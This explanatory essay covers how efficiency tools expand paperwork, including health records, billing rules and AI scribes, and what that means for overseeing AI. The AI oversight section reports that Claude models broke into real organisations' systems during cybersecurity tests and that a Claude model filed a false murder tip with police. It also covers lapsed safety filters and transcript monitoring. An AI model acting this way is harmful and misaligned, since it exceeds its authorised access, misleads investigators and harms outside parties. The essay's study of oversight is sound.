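# Why efficiency tools often expand paperwork, and what that means for AI-assisted oversight

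## What do paperwork, efficiency and oversight mean here?

Documentation burden is the time and effort people spend producing, reading and correcting required records. Doctors bear it when they write up a visit, as do bank staff who report suspicious payments and truck drivers who record their hours. In each of these fields, software has made a single record easier to produce. The records then often grew longer or more numerous, though in some places the burden fell. AI raises the same issue on a larger scale. AI systems automatically record what they do and can draft long documents in minutes, and the companies that build them publish long reports on the dangers of these systems. Much of this material is meant to help people outside the companies catch problems in time.

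"Paperwork" means all required records, whether on paper or on a screen. "Efficiency" means that a record takes less time or money to produce. "Effective oversight" means that someone other than the operator can notice a problem and change what happens, which extensive records alone don't ensure.

### Four quantities

Someone who says that a tool "cut the paperwork" could mean that it reduced the time it takes to write a record, the length of each record, the number of records, or the time people spend reading them. An efficiency tool usually reduces writing time. Its effect on the other three depends on how people respond.

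At a hypothetical firm that maintains lifts, an engineer writes a report on each inspection and a supervisor reads it. The firm then buys software that drafts the reports.

| | Before the software | After the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to write one report | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Length of one report | 2 pages | 5 pages |
| Reports per week | 10 | 24 |
| Total writing time per week | 5 hours | 4 hours |
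| Total reading time per week, at 3 minutes a page | 1 hour | 6 hours |

The reports got longer because the software pastes in each lift's repair history and a page of standard warnings. They got more numerous because the manager, seeing that a report now costs ten minutes, began asking for one after every minor repair. Nobody did anything foolish. Yet the weekly total went from six hours to ten. Had the firm kept its reports as they were, the total would have dropped to two hours and forty minutes. (Economists call the lost part of such a saving a rebound effect.)

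Total writing time is the number of reports multiplied by the time each one takes. With writing three times as fast, the engineer spends more time on it only if the number of reports more than triples. But any increase in pages adds to the supervisor's work, because the software does not speed up reading and each extra page takes another three minutes.

The supervisor would spend those six hours only if she read all 120 pages. If she still has one hour a week, she reads 20. Someone who timed both employees would then see the burden fall from six hours to five, but only because 100 pages went unread.

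### Why the burden is hard to measure

Even in health care, where researchers have studied documentation burden directly, a 2021 review found no standard way to measure it. The review, *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses* by Moy, Schwartz and colleagues, looked for studies that objectively measured the work doctors and nurses do with electronic health records, the software that holds patients' charts. It kept 35 of 3,482 articles. These used seven different notions of effort, four of time, and 11 units of analysis, with some researchers counting minutes per patient and others hours per month.

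The seven notions of effort leave gaps when compared with the four quantities. None of them is the length of a record, and one, "clinical documentation/review", combines writing and reading. It is odd that reading isn't a separate item, since a definition quoted in *A Preliminary Conceptual Framework of Clinical Documentation Burden* includes the demands of "entering and consuming" records.

Even time is hard to measure. In 28 of the 35 studies, researchers took their figures from the record software's usage logs, which exist for troubleshooting and for compliance with US health-privacy law. Only about half of these studies explained how they separated active work from a screen left open. Where researchers set their own limit for idle time, it ranged from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. If a doctor leaves a chart open for five minutes while talking to a patient, some studies would therefore count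 that time as documentation and others would count it as idle.

Later work has not settled how to measure paperwork. Usage logs, direct observation, self-reports and time-and-motion studies "do not measure the same thing", according to a 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* used a single survey question to ask doctors about both time and effort, so its results cannot separate the two. There is also no agreed measure of documentation quality, as Kalsy, Burant and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A human centered design approach to define and measure documentation quality*. A longer note is therefore not necessarily a worse one, and percentages from different studies are usually not comparable. Studies that follow the same people with the same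 instrument before and after a tool is introduced deserve much more weight.

### Five kinds of record

The records that matter for AI differ in who makes them and what a reader can do with them.

A **log** is an automatic record of what a system did, event by event. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". For example, when a nurse opens a patient's chart, the software adds a line with the time, the user and the patient. Logs grow so easily because no one has to decide whether an event is worth recording.

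An **audit trail** is a set of records that lets someone later reconstruct who or what did something, when and on what authority. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms, but asks for enough detail to reconstruct a transaction from beginning to end. Many logs have less detail than that. Suppose an AI agent at an online shop refunds a customer $400, and the log records only the time and the amount. Even millions of such entries would not show who authorised the refunds. An audit trail would also include the customer's complaint, the rule that allows the agent to make refunds of up to $500, and the name of the manager who approved that rule.

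A **system card** is the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the tests the company ran before release and compares the new model with a more capable one already on sale.

A **risk report** is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and the safeguards around them. It rates the risk of four kinds of catastrophe, and its rating for sabotage by an AI model was "very low but not negligible". A system card shares much of this content but comes out with each model, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a risk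 report every three to six months. The company has since added more frequent standalone reports on model behaviour, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lift manufacturer might claim that a lift is safe for eight passengers because the cable holds many times their weight and a brake stops the car if the cable snaps. It would attach test results for both. Among AI documents, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* comes close. It argued that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, and Anthropic gave the redacted passages to an internal team of critics and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Unlike a risk report, which can conclude that the danger is high, a safety case always argues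 that the system is safe enough, so critics at least know which claim to attack.

### From a record to an action

These documents are useful for control only if they are accurate and somebody with the power to act on them reads them, understands them and then acts. Otherwise, they may still be useful for billing or for a defence in court.

The steps follow from an account of oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would reduce the risk. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose the action, though not perfect knowledge. They need self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) illustrates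 with an overseer who is neither tired nor drunk. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly. For a record to supply the knowledge they need, it must be accurate, and they must read and understand it. Whether they then act depends on their self-control and intentions.

Recent events at Anthropic illustrate most of the steps, partly because the company has published so much about its own failures.

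*Accuracy.* The summary of Anthropic's February risk report listed real-time filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse among the company's protections. In August, Anthropic disclosed that those filters had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February summary did not mention this, so even a careful reader would have overestimated the protections. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a persistent gap between an organisation's formal records and its practice.

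*Reading.* In July 2026, prompted by an OpenAI disclosure about its own models, Anthropic went back through the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in three separate cases, the earliest in April. The evidence was already in storage. Once staff looked, they halted the tests the same day and had identified all three cases by the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had skipped a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At that scale, reading the records no longer means that a person goes through each one.

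*Understanding.* A reader can have a document and still be unable to judge it. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, a risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if the cuts leave a reader of the public version unable to "meaningfully assess" whether they agree with the conclusions. For its most capable models, the company promises an outside review whenever that happens.

*Power.* Those outside reviewers receive a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. But under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on how risky competitors are. A reviewer who found a grave error could object publicly but could not block the decision. Public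 criticism can influence a company, so the reviewer would still have more power than the "mere observer" whom Sterz and colleagues rule out.

A person overseeing a system may have a good display and a working button and still fail to act when it matters. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

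All of this also has to happen in time. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, nine days after that. The delay did little damage because a spam filter had kept the tip from the homicide investigators, but it could easily have done more.

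A record leads to action only if all five steps succeed, so small weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, a record leads to action about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Producing more records doesn't improve the later steps, and it can make reading worse. In the lift firm, a fault noted on a single page now has a one-in-six chance of being read by the supervisor, unless the software also helps her pick the right pages.

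### Two separate claims

People who complain about paperwork tend to conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that tools that make records easier to produce increase the amount of paperwork. The second is that the extra paperwork fails to improve oversight.

Anthropic's stored transcripts are a case where more records helped. Automatic storage produced far more text than anyone could read, and the company used that text to find break-ins that, as far as it could establish, the victims had not noticed. This was the operator checking itself, so it falls short of effective oversight until an outsider can do the same, but the records were clearly worth having. Conversely, if a new law made the lift firm type a monthly form and the regulator filed the forms unread, the added paperwork would be useless even though no efficiency tool had caused it.

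The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test whether tools increase paperwork by counting pages, records and hours before and after a tool arrives. To judge whether the extra paperwork improves oversight, they need evidence of what overseers caught and what they changed as a result, which is much scarcer. Only 16 of the 35 studies that Moy and colleagues reviewed looked at any effect on clinicians or patients.

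## Did electronic health records add to clinicians' documentation?

American clinical notes grew much longer in the years after electronic records spread, and much of the added text is repetition. It is less clear whether doctors now spend more time writing notes.

Electronic health records spread quickly because the HITECH Act of 2009 gave hospitals and medical practices federal financial incentives to replace paper charts with software. Paper notes had been short. Frayha (2025) points out in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* that nobody expected a handwritten note to run to several pages, so doctors had to choose what to include. After the switch to software, notes grew longer with redundant or irrelevant text, a problem clinicians came to call "note bloat".

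### How much longer notes became

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, counted the words in 2.7 million outpatient notes that 6,228 clinicians wrote between 2009 and 2018 at Oregon Health & Science University, a large academic medical center in Portland. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words to 642. Growth ranged from 50% in primary care to 84% in the adult specialties.

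Notes also became more redundant. The median share of a note's words that appeared in the same order in the same author's previous note on that patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Combined with the median note lengths, these figures suggest that repeated text grew from about 190 words per note to about 380, while new text grew from about 210 to 265. Repetition would then account for about three-quarters of the growth. This is a rough calculation, because the redundancy figures come from a smaller set of about a million notes.

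The Oregon hospital had used the same software since 2005–06, so these figures describe changes over a decade of electronic records, not the effect of switching from paper. They also come from a single institution. Epic, which makes the software, estimated that its clients' notes doubled in length over the same years, but it did not publish its method.

In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a passage as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates, not counting anything a clinician had paraphrased. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from earlier notes by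 the same writer, and the rest came from colleagues' notes.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. I put less weight on this rise than on the total because the archive begins in January 2015, so a passage copied from a 2014 note would presumably have counted as new. The hospitals also changed their inpatient software partway through.

Someone has to read all this text, at least in principle. Steinkamp and colleagues estimated that a doctor with ten patients in a day would be responsible for reading at least 85 single-spaced pages, spread over 691 notes.

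### How software lengthens a note

A template is a block of prewritten text that a doctor inserts with a click or a short code. It often contains default findings, such as a normal heart and lung examination. Automatic import pulls material from elsewhere in the chart, such as the medication list or the latest lab results. With copy-forward, the doctor starts from the previous note and edits it.

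Suppose a doctor sees the same patient four times in a year for high blood pressure and types 60 new words at each visit. Her template adds 150 words every time. Imported data adds 120 words at the first visit and 20 more at each later one, as test results accumulate. She also copies forward whatever she typed before, since most of it is still true.

| Visit | Newly typed | Template | Imported | Copied forward | Total words |
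| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 150 | 120 | 0 | 330 |
| 2 | 60 | 150 | 140 | 60 | 410 |
| 3 | 60 | 150 | 160 | 120 | 490 |
| 4 | 60 | 150 | 180 | 180 | 570 |

The fourth note is 73% longer than the first, although the doctor typed no more for it. A colleague who opens all four notes has to read 1,800 words to find the 240 the doctor typed. Some of the other text may be false, because a template can fill in normal findings for an examination that never took place, and copying can repeat an old mistake in every later note.

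In the average Oregon note in 2018, clinicians typed 29% of the text, 56% came from templates and 15% was copied. Templates contributed almost four times as much text as copy-and-paste, although copy-and-paste gets most of the blame for note bloat. Notes were about 1.6% longer for each additional percentage point of templated text, and the association was nearly the same for copied text. Part of this association is arithmetic, since inserting a long template raises both the templated share and the note's length.

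Copying does not seem to save much time. In *Physician Note Composition Patterns and Time on the EHR Across Specialty Types*, Rotenstein, Apathy and colleagues grouped 215,207 American physicians by how they composed their notes in 2020 and 2021. Those who mostly copied and pasted wrote the longest notes, at about 6,800 characters, and those who mostly typed wrote the shortest, at about 3,400. Yet both groups spent 13 to 14 minutes per visit on notes. Physicians who relied mainly on templates spent about 8 minutes, and those who dictated spent under 5. But the groups treat different patients. Most of the heavy copiers were medical specialists, whose patients may have longer histories to record.

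Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to the way the software organises information. It requires a new document for each visit and each author. An important fact from last year is therefore in an old note that few people will open, and the easiest way to keep it visible is to paste it into today's. A ban on copying would leave the facts scattered. The average telephone note at Pennsylvania contained only 42 new words, so a reader would need to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. But each copy also makes the record longer and harder to search, which gives the next doctor another reason to copy. They propose replacing the separate notes with a shared document that clinicians edit, while the software keeps the old versions.

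### Time at the screen

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers followed 57 physicians in four specialties for 430 hours. The physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on electronic records and desk work, and 27.0% face to face with patients. Twenty-one of them also kept diaries and reported another one to two hours of work each night. The practices were self-selected and high-performing, so other doctors may spend their time differently.

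*Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of usage logs from 142 family physicians in Wisconsin and checked them against 63 hours of direct observation. When the figures were scaled to full-time work, a physician spent 355 minutes of an 11.4-hour workday in the software. Writing documentation took 84 of those minutes and reading notes took 60. Handling messages, refills and test results in the inbox took another 84, and entering orders took 43.

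Less than a quarter of the screen time went to writing documentation. Much of the rest was work that the software had created or had shifted to doctors from other people. Patients' use of the online portal at these clinics rose by 62% between 2013 and 2016, while office visits per patient stayed flat. Doctors also typed orders, such as X-ray requests, that they had once given to staff aloud.

*More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trend in a later period at the same university, following 141 primary care physicians from 2019 to 2023. Total time in the software per eight hours of scheduled appointments rose by 7.8%. Time on orders rose by 59% and inbox time by 24%, but time in notes rose by only 2.3%. Measuring only time in notes would have missed nearly all of the increase.

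None of these studies has a baseline from the paper era, when doctors also wrote notes, and direct comparisons between electronic and paper records are rare. In *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, a national study of resident doctors, those with electronic records spent 44.1% of their time on tasks that neither involved a patient nor needed a doctor, compared with 37.3% for those on paper. The difference is about 16 minutes over a four-hour observation. But hospitals that still use paper probably differ in other ways, and the category does not isolate documentation.

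Some evidence also favours electronic records. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a literature review, describes a trial in which clinicians rated their mental workload during ward rounds. Electronic records scored better than paper on all six scales of a standard questionnaire. The review also describes places where workload rose, often because systems did not connect and staff had to enter the same information twice.

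### The 2021 billing-rule change

American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, and higher levels pay more. Under rules from the 1990s, the level depended partly on what the doctor's note contained. The doctor had to record a history of the illness, a physical examination and a "review of systems" (questions about symptoms in different parts of the body). This gave doctors a reason to include these items even when they were irrelevant to the visit.

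On January 1, 2021, the agency that runs Medicare dropped these elements from the calculation. Doctors could choose the level based on the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent. If the old requirements had kept notes long, notes should have become shorter after the change.

Apathy, Hare and colleagues compared more than 300,000 clinicians before and after the rule change, and Apathy described the results for Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. At first, notes stayed as long as before and took as long to write, but billing shifted immediately towards the higher-paying levels. Dermatologists, for example, went from billing 22% of visits at level 4 to 34%. The new rule did not cause all of the general shift, since Epic's *More new and existing patient visits coded at level of service four* shows that level 4 billing for established patients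 had been rising since 2017. Still, clinics could evidently adapt to the rule within weeks where it affected their income. Apathy suggests that doctors may need longer to change a writing style they have developed over years.

A longer study had more mixed results. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.7 billion notes that 166,318 outpatient clinicians wrote from May 2020 to April 2023. The team works for Epic's research arm and used the company's own data.

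| | May 2020 | April 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average note length (characters) | 4,628 | 5,002 | +8.1% |
| Average writing time per note (minutes) | 5.4 | 4.8 | −11.1% |

Clinicians thus produced about 22% more text per minute. They also spent less time reviewing charts, so probably no one read the extra text more carefully.

The rule may have slowed the growth of notes, even though they grew 8.1% over the three years studied. That is under 3% a year, while Epic's estimate of a doubling between 2009 and 2018 implies about 8% a year and the Oregon figures imply about 5%. However, these figures come from different samples, and the slowdown could have started before 2021. The 8.1% rise is weak evidence that the rule failed, because the change applied to everyone on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and the starting point was the first spring of the pandemic.

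Clinicians also varied considerably around the average. About 40% shortened their notes, and nearly 90% spent less time on each one. Some would have done so without any new rule, because their patients or their jobs within the clinic changed. But organisations where notes got shorter had also cut back on templates and copying, while copying increased where notes got longer.

Most physicians who cut either the length of their notes or the time they spent on them did not cut both. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023) covers 130,079 physicians in the first five months of 2021. It found that 15,647 reduced only note length, 15,417 reduced only time, and 6,793 reduced both. Notes got shorter mainly because they contained less copied and templated text, while time savings came mainly from less typing and from colleagues writing more of the note. This makes sense because a template takes a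 second to insert, so a doctor who leaves it out saves almost none of her own time, but whoever reads the note later benefits.

The agency expected the change to save only 19 seconds per visit, according to Medical Economics, or about six minutes over a day of 20 visits. Epic's figures show a drop of 36 seconds per note, though dictation software and extra help from staff could explain some of it. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in average documentation time over the first four months among more than 18,000 physicians who used software from Epic's competitor Cerner.

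Notes could also have improved without getting shorter. *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes a survey in which primary care physicians said their documentation time had become more "clinically meaningful". The American Medical Association funded the survey and had developed the new rules, so it had an interest in the result. Doctors may have used the time they saved on compulsory text to write something more useful, a possibility that *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* also raises.

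### The same software in other countries

Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst, physicians who had helped hospitals in the United States and abroad install electronic records, noticed that doctors in Australia and Singapore were excited about them, while Americans rolled their eyes. In Epic's data, they found that American notes were on average four times as long as those in other countries, as White (2018) reports in *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking*. They blamed text that American doctors include for compliance and reimbursement.

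The time clinicians spend on notes differs much less between the United States and other countries than the length of the notes does. Epic's usage logs from January to August 2019 cover 348 American health systems and 23 in other countries. American clinicians spent 41 minutes a day on notes, about a third more than the 31 minutes spent by clinicians elsewhere. The software had generated 78% of the text in American notes and 61% elsewhere.

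These figures suggest that most of the additional American text is automated. If a foreign note has 100 words, about 61 are automated. An American note would then have 400 words, about 310 of them automated, so automated text would account for roughly 250 of the 300 extra words. The two comparisons use different samples, so the exact split is uncertain, but a mostly automated increase would explain how American notes could be four times as long without taking nearly four times as long to write.

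The comparison is good evidence that the software does not force clinicians to write long notes, since thousands of them use the same product and write short ones. It is much weaker evidence about why Americans write long ones. The United States differs from the other countries in how it pays doctors, but also in malpractice law, medical training and the mix of patients. Twenty-three foreign health systems are too few to separate these causes. We also don't know how long notes in those countries were on paper, so they could have doubled after the software arrived and still be a quarter of the American length.

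### How much is due to the software?

The billing requirements are older than the growth in notes. Journal of AHIMA's *Despite clinical documentation changes note bloat remains* dates them to the 1990s, when most doctors still wrote by hand. Because the requirements stayed the same, they cannot by themselves explain why notes grew by 60% between 2009 and 2018, but they could in combination with software that made them easier to meet. A doctor who has to write out a normal examination of ten body systems by hand will keep it short or leave it out, but with a template she can include all ten at every visit.

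The Oregon data offer some support for a billing effect. Notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than those for level 3 visits, after Rule and colleagues adjusted for the year, the note writer's experience and several other factors. But sicker patients justify both a higher bill and a longer note, so we can't tell how much of the extra text was written for the insurer.

The added documentation is harder to attribute directly to HITECH, at least in Oregon, where the software was in place years before the Act. The Act probably contributed mainly by spreading the same tools to the rest of the country. The government also made many other regulatory changes in that decade, and none of these studies can separate their effects.

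In any given year, an Oregon clinician who had joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar colleague who had joined in 2005, even though both used the same software under the same billing rules. Trainees also wrote notes 26% longer than other clinicians did. Rule and colleagues had not predicted the difference between longer-serving and newer staff and could not explain it. One plausible reason is that people who learned to write notes on paper, or from colleagues who had, still wrote somewhat more briefly out of habit.

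Experiments with templates give the clearest evidence of cause and effect. Frayha describes one in which medical students received a lesson in note-writing and a shorter template that imported very little data. Their notes were 35% shorter than a control group's, took less time to write, and were more accurate and better organised. Writing shorter notes may have been easier for students because they do not bill for visits. However, Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which residents, who are practising doctors in training, also wrote shorter and better notes after similar changes. The law was the same for everyone in these experiments, so the template's design and the training must have made the difference.

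Liability is the explanation with the least evidence. None of these studies measured its effect, though fear of a lawsuit could plausibly lead a doctor to leave a paragraph in, and Frayha lists malpractice lawyers and risk managers among the people doctors now write for. Notes remained lengthy after 2021, which is equally consistent with fear of lawsuits and with doctors not having changed their templates.

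Conditions specific to the United States probably explain more of the length of American notes than the software alone does. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why doctors abroad write short notes with the same product. But these conditions had much less effect when every word took effort to write, and the software removed most of that effort.

### What the records improved

Rule and colleagues credit the move from paper to electronic records with safer medication, closer adherence to clinical guidelines and abundant data for research. But Arndt and colleagues say there is minimal evidence that electronic ordering makes patients safer, and suggest letting staff enter orders that doctors give aloud or on a checklist. The two views are partly compatible, because ordering is only one part of the system and the software may improve safety in other ways, such as by giving everyone the same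 legible list of a patient's medications.

These benefits do not depend on long notes. To warn a doctor about a patient's penicillin allergy, the software needs only an entry in the allergy list and an order for the drug, whether the day's note has 400 words or 640. A hospital could therefore cut its note templates by half and keep the safety checks.

Electronic records also allowed some oversight that was impossible with paper folders, which keep no trace of who has read them. As Arndt and colleagues point out, health systems can search the usage logs for employees who opened a patient's record without good reason.

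## Have AI scribes reduced the documentation load?

In the best studies, AI scribes saved doctors between zero and about 20 minutes of writing a day. Notes got longer in some places and shorter in others. American insurers say the tools lead to bigger bills, and both hospitals and insurers now use AI in the disputes that follow.

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The doctor starts the recording, often on a phone, and a language model turns the conversation into the usual sections of a note. The doctor then reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it. Checking replaces most of the typing, so the tool saves time only if the doctor can check and correct a draft faster than she could have written the note.

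### How much time doctors save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a product called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Physicians with Nabla cut their average writing time by 41 seconds per note, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds per note, or just under eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. DAX made no significant difference.

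Without a control group, the estimated benefit of Nabla would have been almost twice as large. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which the same problem shows up. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 among the other physicians.

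The UCLA averages also include many visits without a scribe, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where physicians used it, it saved an average of about 78 seconds in each of them (23 ÷ 0.295). A doctor who used it for every patient might save less per visit, since the physicians presumably chose visits where they expected it to work well.

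Another randomised trial found a larger effect. It used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but chance decides when, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the 66 practitioners, in two US states, spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes with the scribe (confidence interval roughly 10 to 33). Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result depended on a few extreme days and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations.

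The largest comparison appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2026 and was not randomised. Over more than two years at five US hospitals, researchers compared about 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, a drop of 10%. Their total time in the records software fell by only 13 minutes, so a little of the saved time seems to have gone to other work in the software. Time in the software outside work hours did not change significantly. Scribe users saw half a patient more per week, which brought in $167 a month.

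Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often. The tool may simply suit those clinicians best. However, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* that frequent and infrequent users at Stanford's emergency department saved about the same amount per patient. This suggests the saving depends mostly on how often a doctor turns the scribe on.

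At Stanford, the scribe was associated with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient during the shift and 9 more seconds after it. Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that this would save 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients if physicians used the scribe for all of them. Physicians used it for 18% of patients, which works out to between four and five minutes saved per shift.

These figures all come from software logs, which can misjudge how long someone was working. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) instead used observers to time 535 consultations with 12 family doctors in the Netherlands. Each doctor worked two days without a scribe and then two days with one. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe, but consultations did not get significantly shorter. An earlier study that used continuous observation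 found no significant change in documentation time.

### Less effort, even without less time

Doctors also tend to report that documentation takes less effort with a scribe. In the UCLA trial, the DAX group rated its workload about 40 points lower than the control group did on a 400-point scale, although DAX saved no measurable time. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with both products. Practitioners in the stepped-wedge trial also reported less exhaustion. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, thinks the minutes saved are too few to fully explain such changes.

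Some of the Dutch doctors offered the explanation that correcting a draft takes less mental effort than writing one. Expectations may also have affected the ratings, because participants knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool that is supposed to help may rate their work more favorably. Still, measuring only minutes would probably understate how much scribes help the person writing the note.

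### Longer notes in some places, shorter in others

Researchers have paid much less attention to the length of notes. Of the six real-world studies that met Kanaparthy and colleagues' criteria, only two reported it. In one, notes by 12 dermatologists grew by 30 to 50 words, although the doctors' own contribution shrank by nearly half. In the other, notes by 19 frequent users grew by 542 characters, or about 90 words.

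Those 19 clinicians saved an average of 1.8 minutes per visit. At 240 words a minute, the extra 90 words take each reader about 22 seconds, so five colleagues would have to read the whole note to cancel the writer's saving. For most notes, the scribe still saves time overall, though the net saving will shrink if notes keep growing, as they did for a decade under electronic records.

Notes also got longer in the Dutch study. The treatment plan section grew by 57%, the assessment by 19%, and the patient's own account by 15%. Yet the notes contained 20% fewer symptoms, so longer notes were not always more complete. Dutch doctors do not bill under American rules, so those rules cannot be the only reason scribes lengthen notes. A conversation contains more words about the plan than a busy doctor would type.

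Among Stanford's emergency physicians, by contrast, notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter, about 6% of the average length, after adjustment for differences between patients. One possible reason is that their notes were already long. Without a scribe they averaged about 11,000 characters, more than twice the average that Epic reported for American outpatient notes in 2023, so the AI's summary may have replaced even wordier text.

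However, the Stanford physicians chose when to use the scribe, and the patients they used it for were younger and less seriously ill. Preiksaitis and colleagues checked whether easier cases could explain the results. Time on orders and messages, which a scribe should not affect, barely differed between visits with and without a scribe, which is fairly reassuring. They also shuffled the "used a scribe" label at random among each doctor's visits and found an average effect close to zero. This check is less informative than they suggest, because shuffling also breaks any link between scribe use and easier patients. The average would have been close to zero whether or not easier cases explained the results.

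### Are the notes any good?

Writing a note faster does not help its reader if the note is wrong. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that both products "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild patient-safety event. The Dutch doctors corrected nearly every draft. Almost all of them said the tool summarised the physical examination incorrectly, so they typed that section by hand. One doctor worried about no longer writing the summary, because writing it had been part of how he or she reasoned about the patient.

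The most direct test of quality comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its researchers played recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians and had them write notes. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case, including on accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

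That comparison is between AI drafts and finished human notes, but in a clinic a doctor is supposed to correct the draft first. The clinicians were also working from a recording rather than writing up the last patient of a long day. In the stepped-wedge trial, conducted in working clinics, average quality ratings ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. The two results are compatible if doctors fix most of the errors. The quality of the notes would then depend on doctors continuing to read the drafts closely, and people tend to check a machine's output less carefully once they trust it.

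### From the note to the bill

In the United States, a note is also the basis for a bill. Office visits are billed by level of complexity. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a fixed amount for a group of similar diagnoses, and a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move the stay into a better-paid group. Coding intensity is the share of visits or admissions billed at higher-paying levels of complexity.

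AI can raise coding intensity in two ways. A scribe writes down more of what the patient and doctor discussed, and separate coding software searches notes and laboratory results for conditions the hospital could add to the claim. Vendors advertise the extra revenue. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor tells hospitals its scribe brings in an additional $13,000 per clinician each year.

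Coding intensity has clearly increased. It is much harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI, because the main analyses lack a suitable comparison group.

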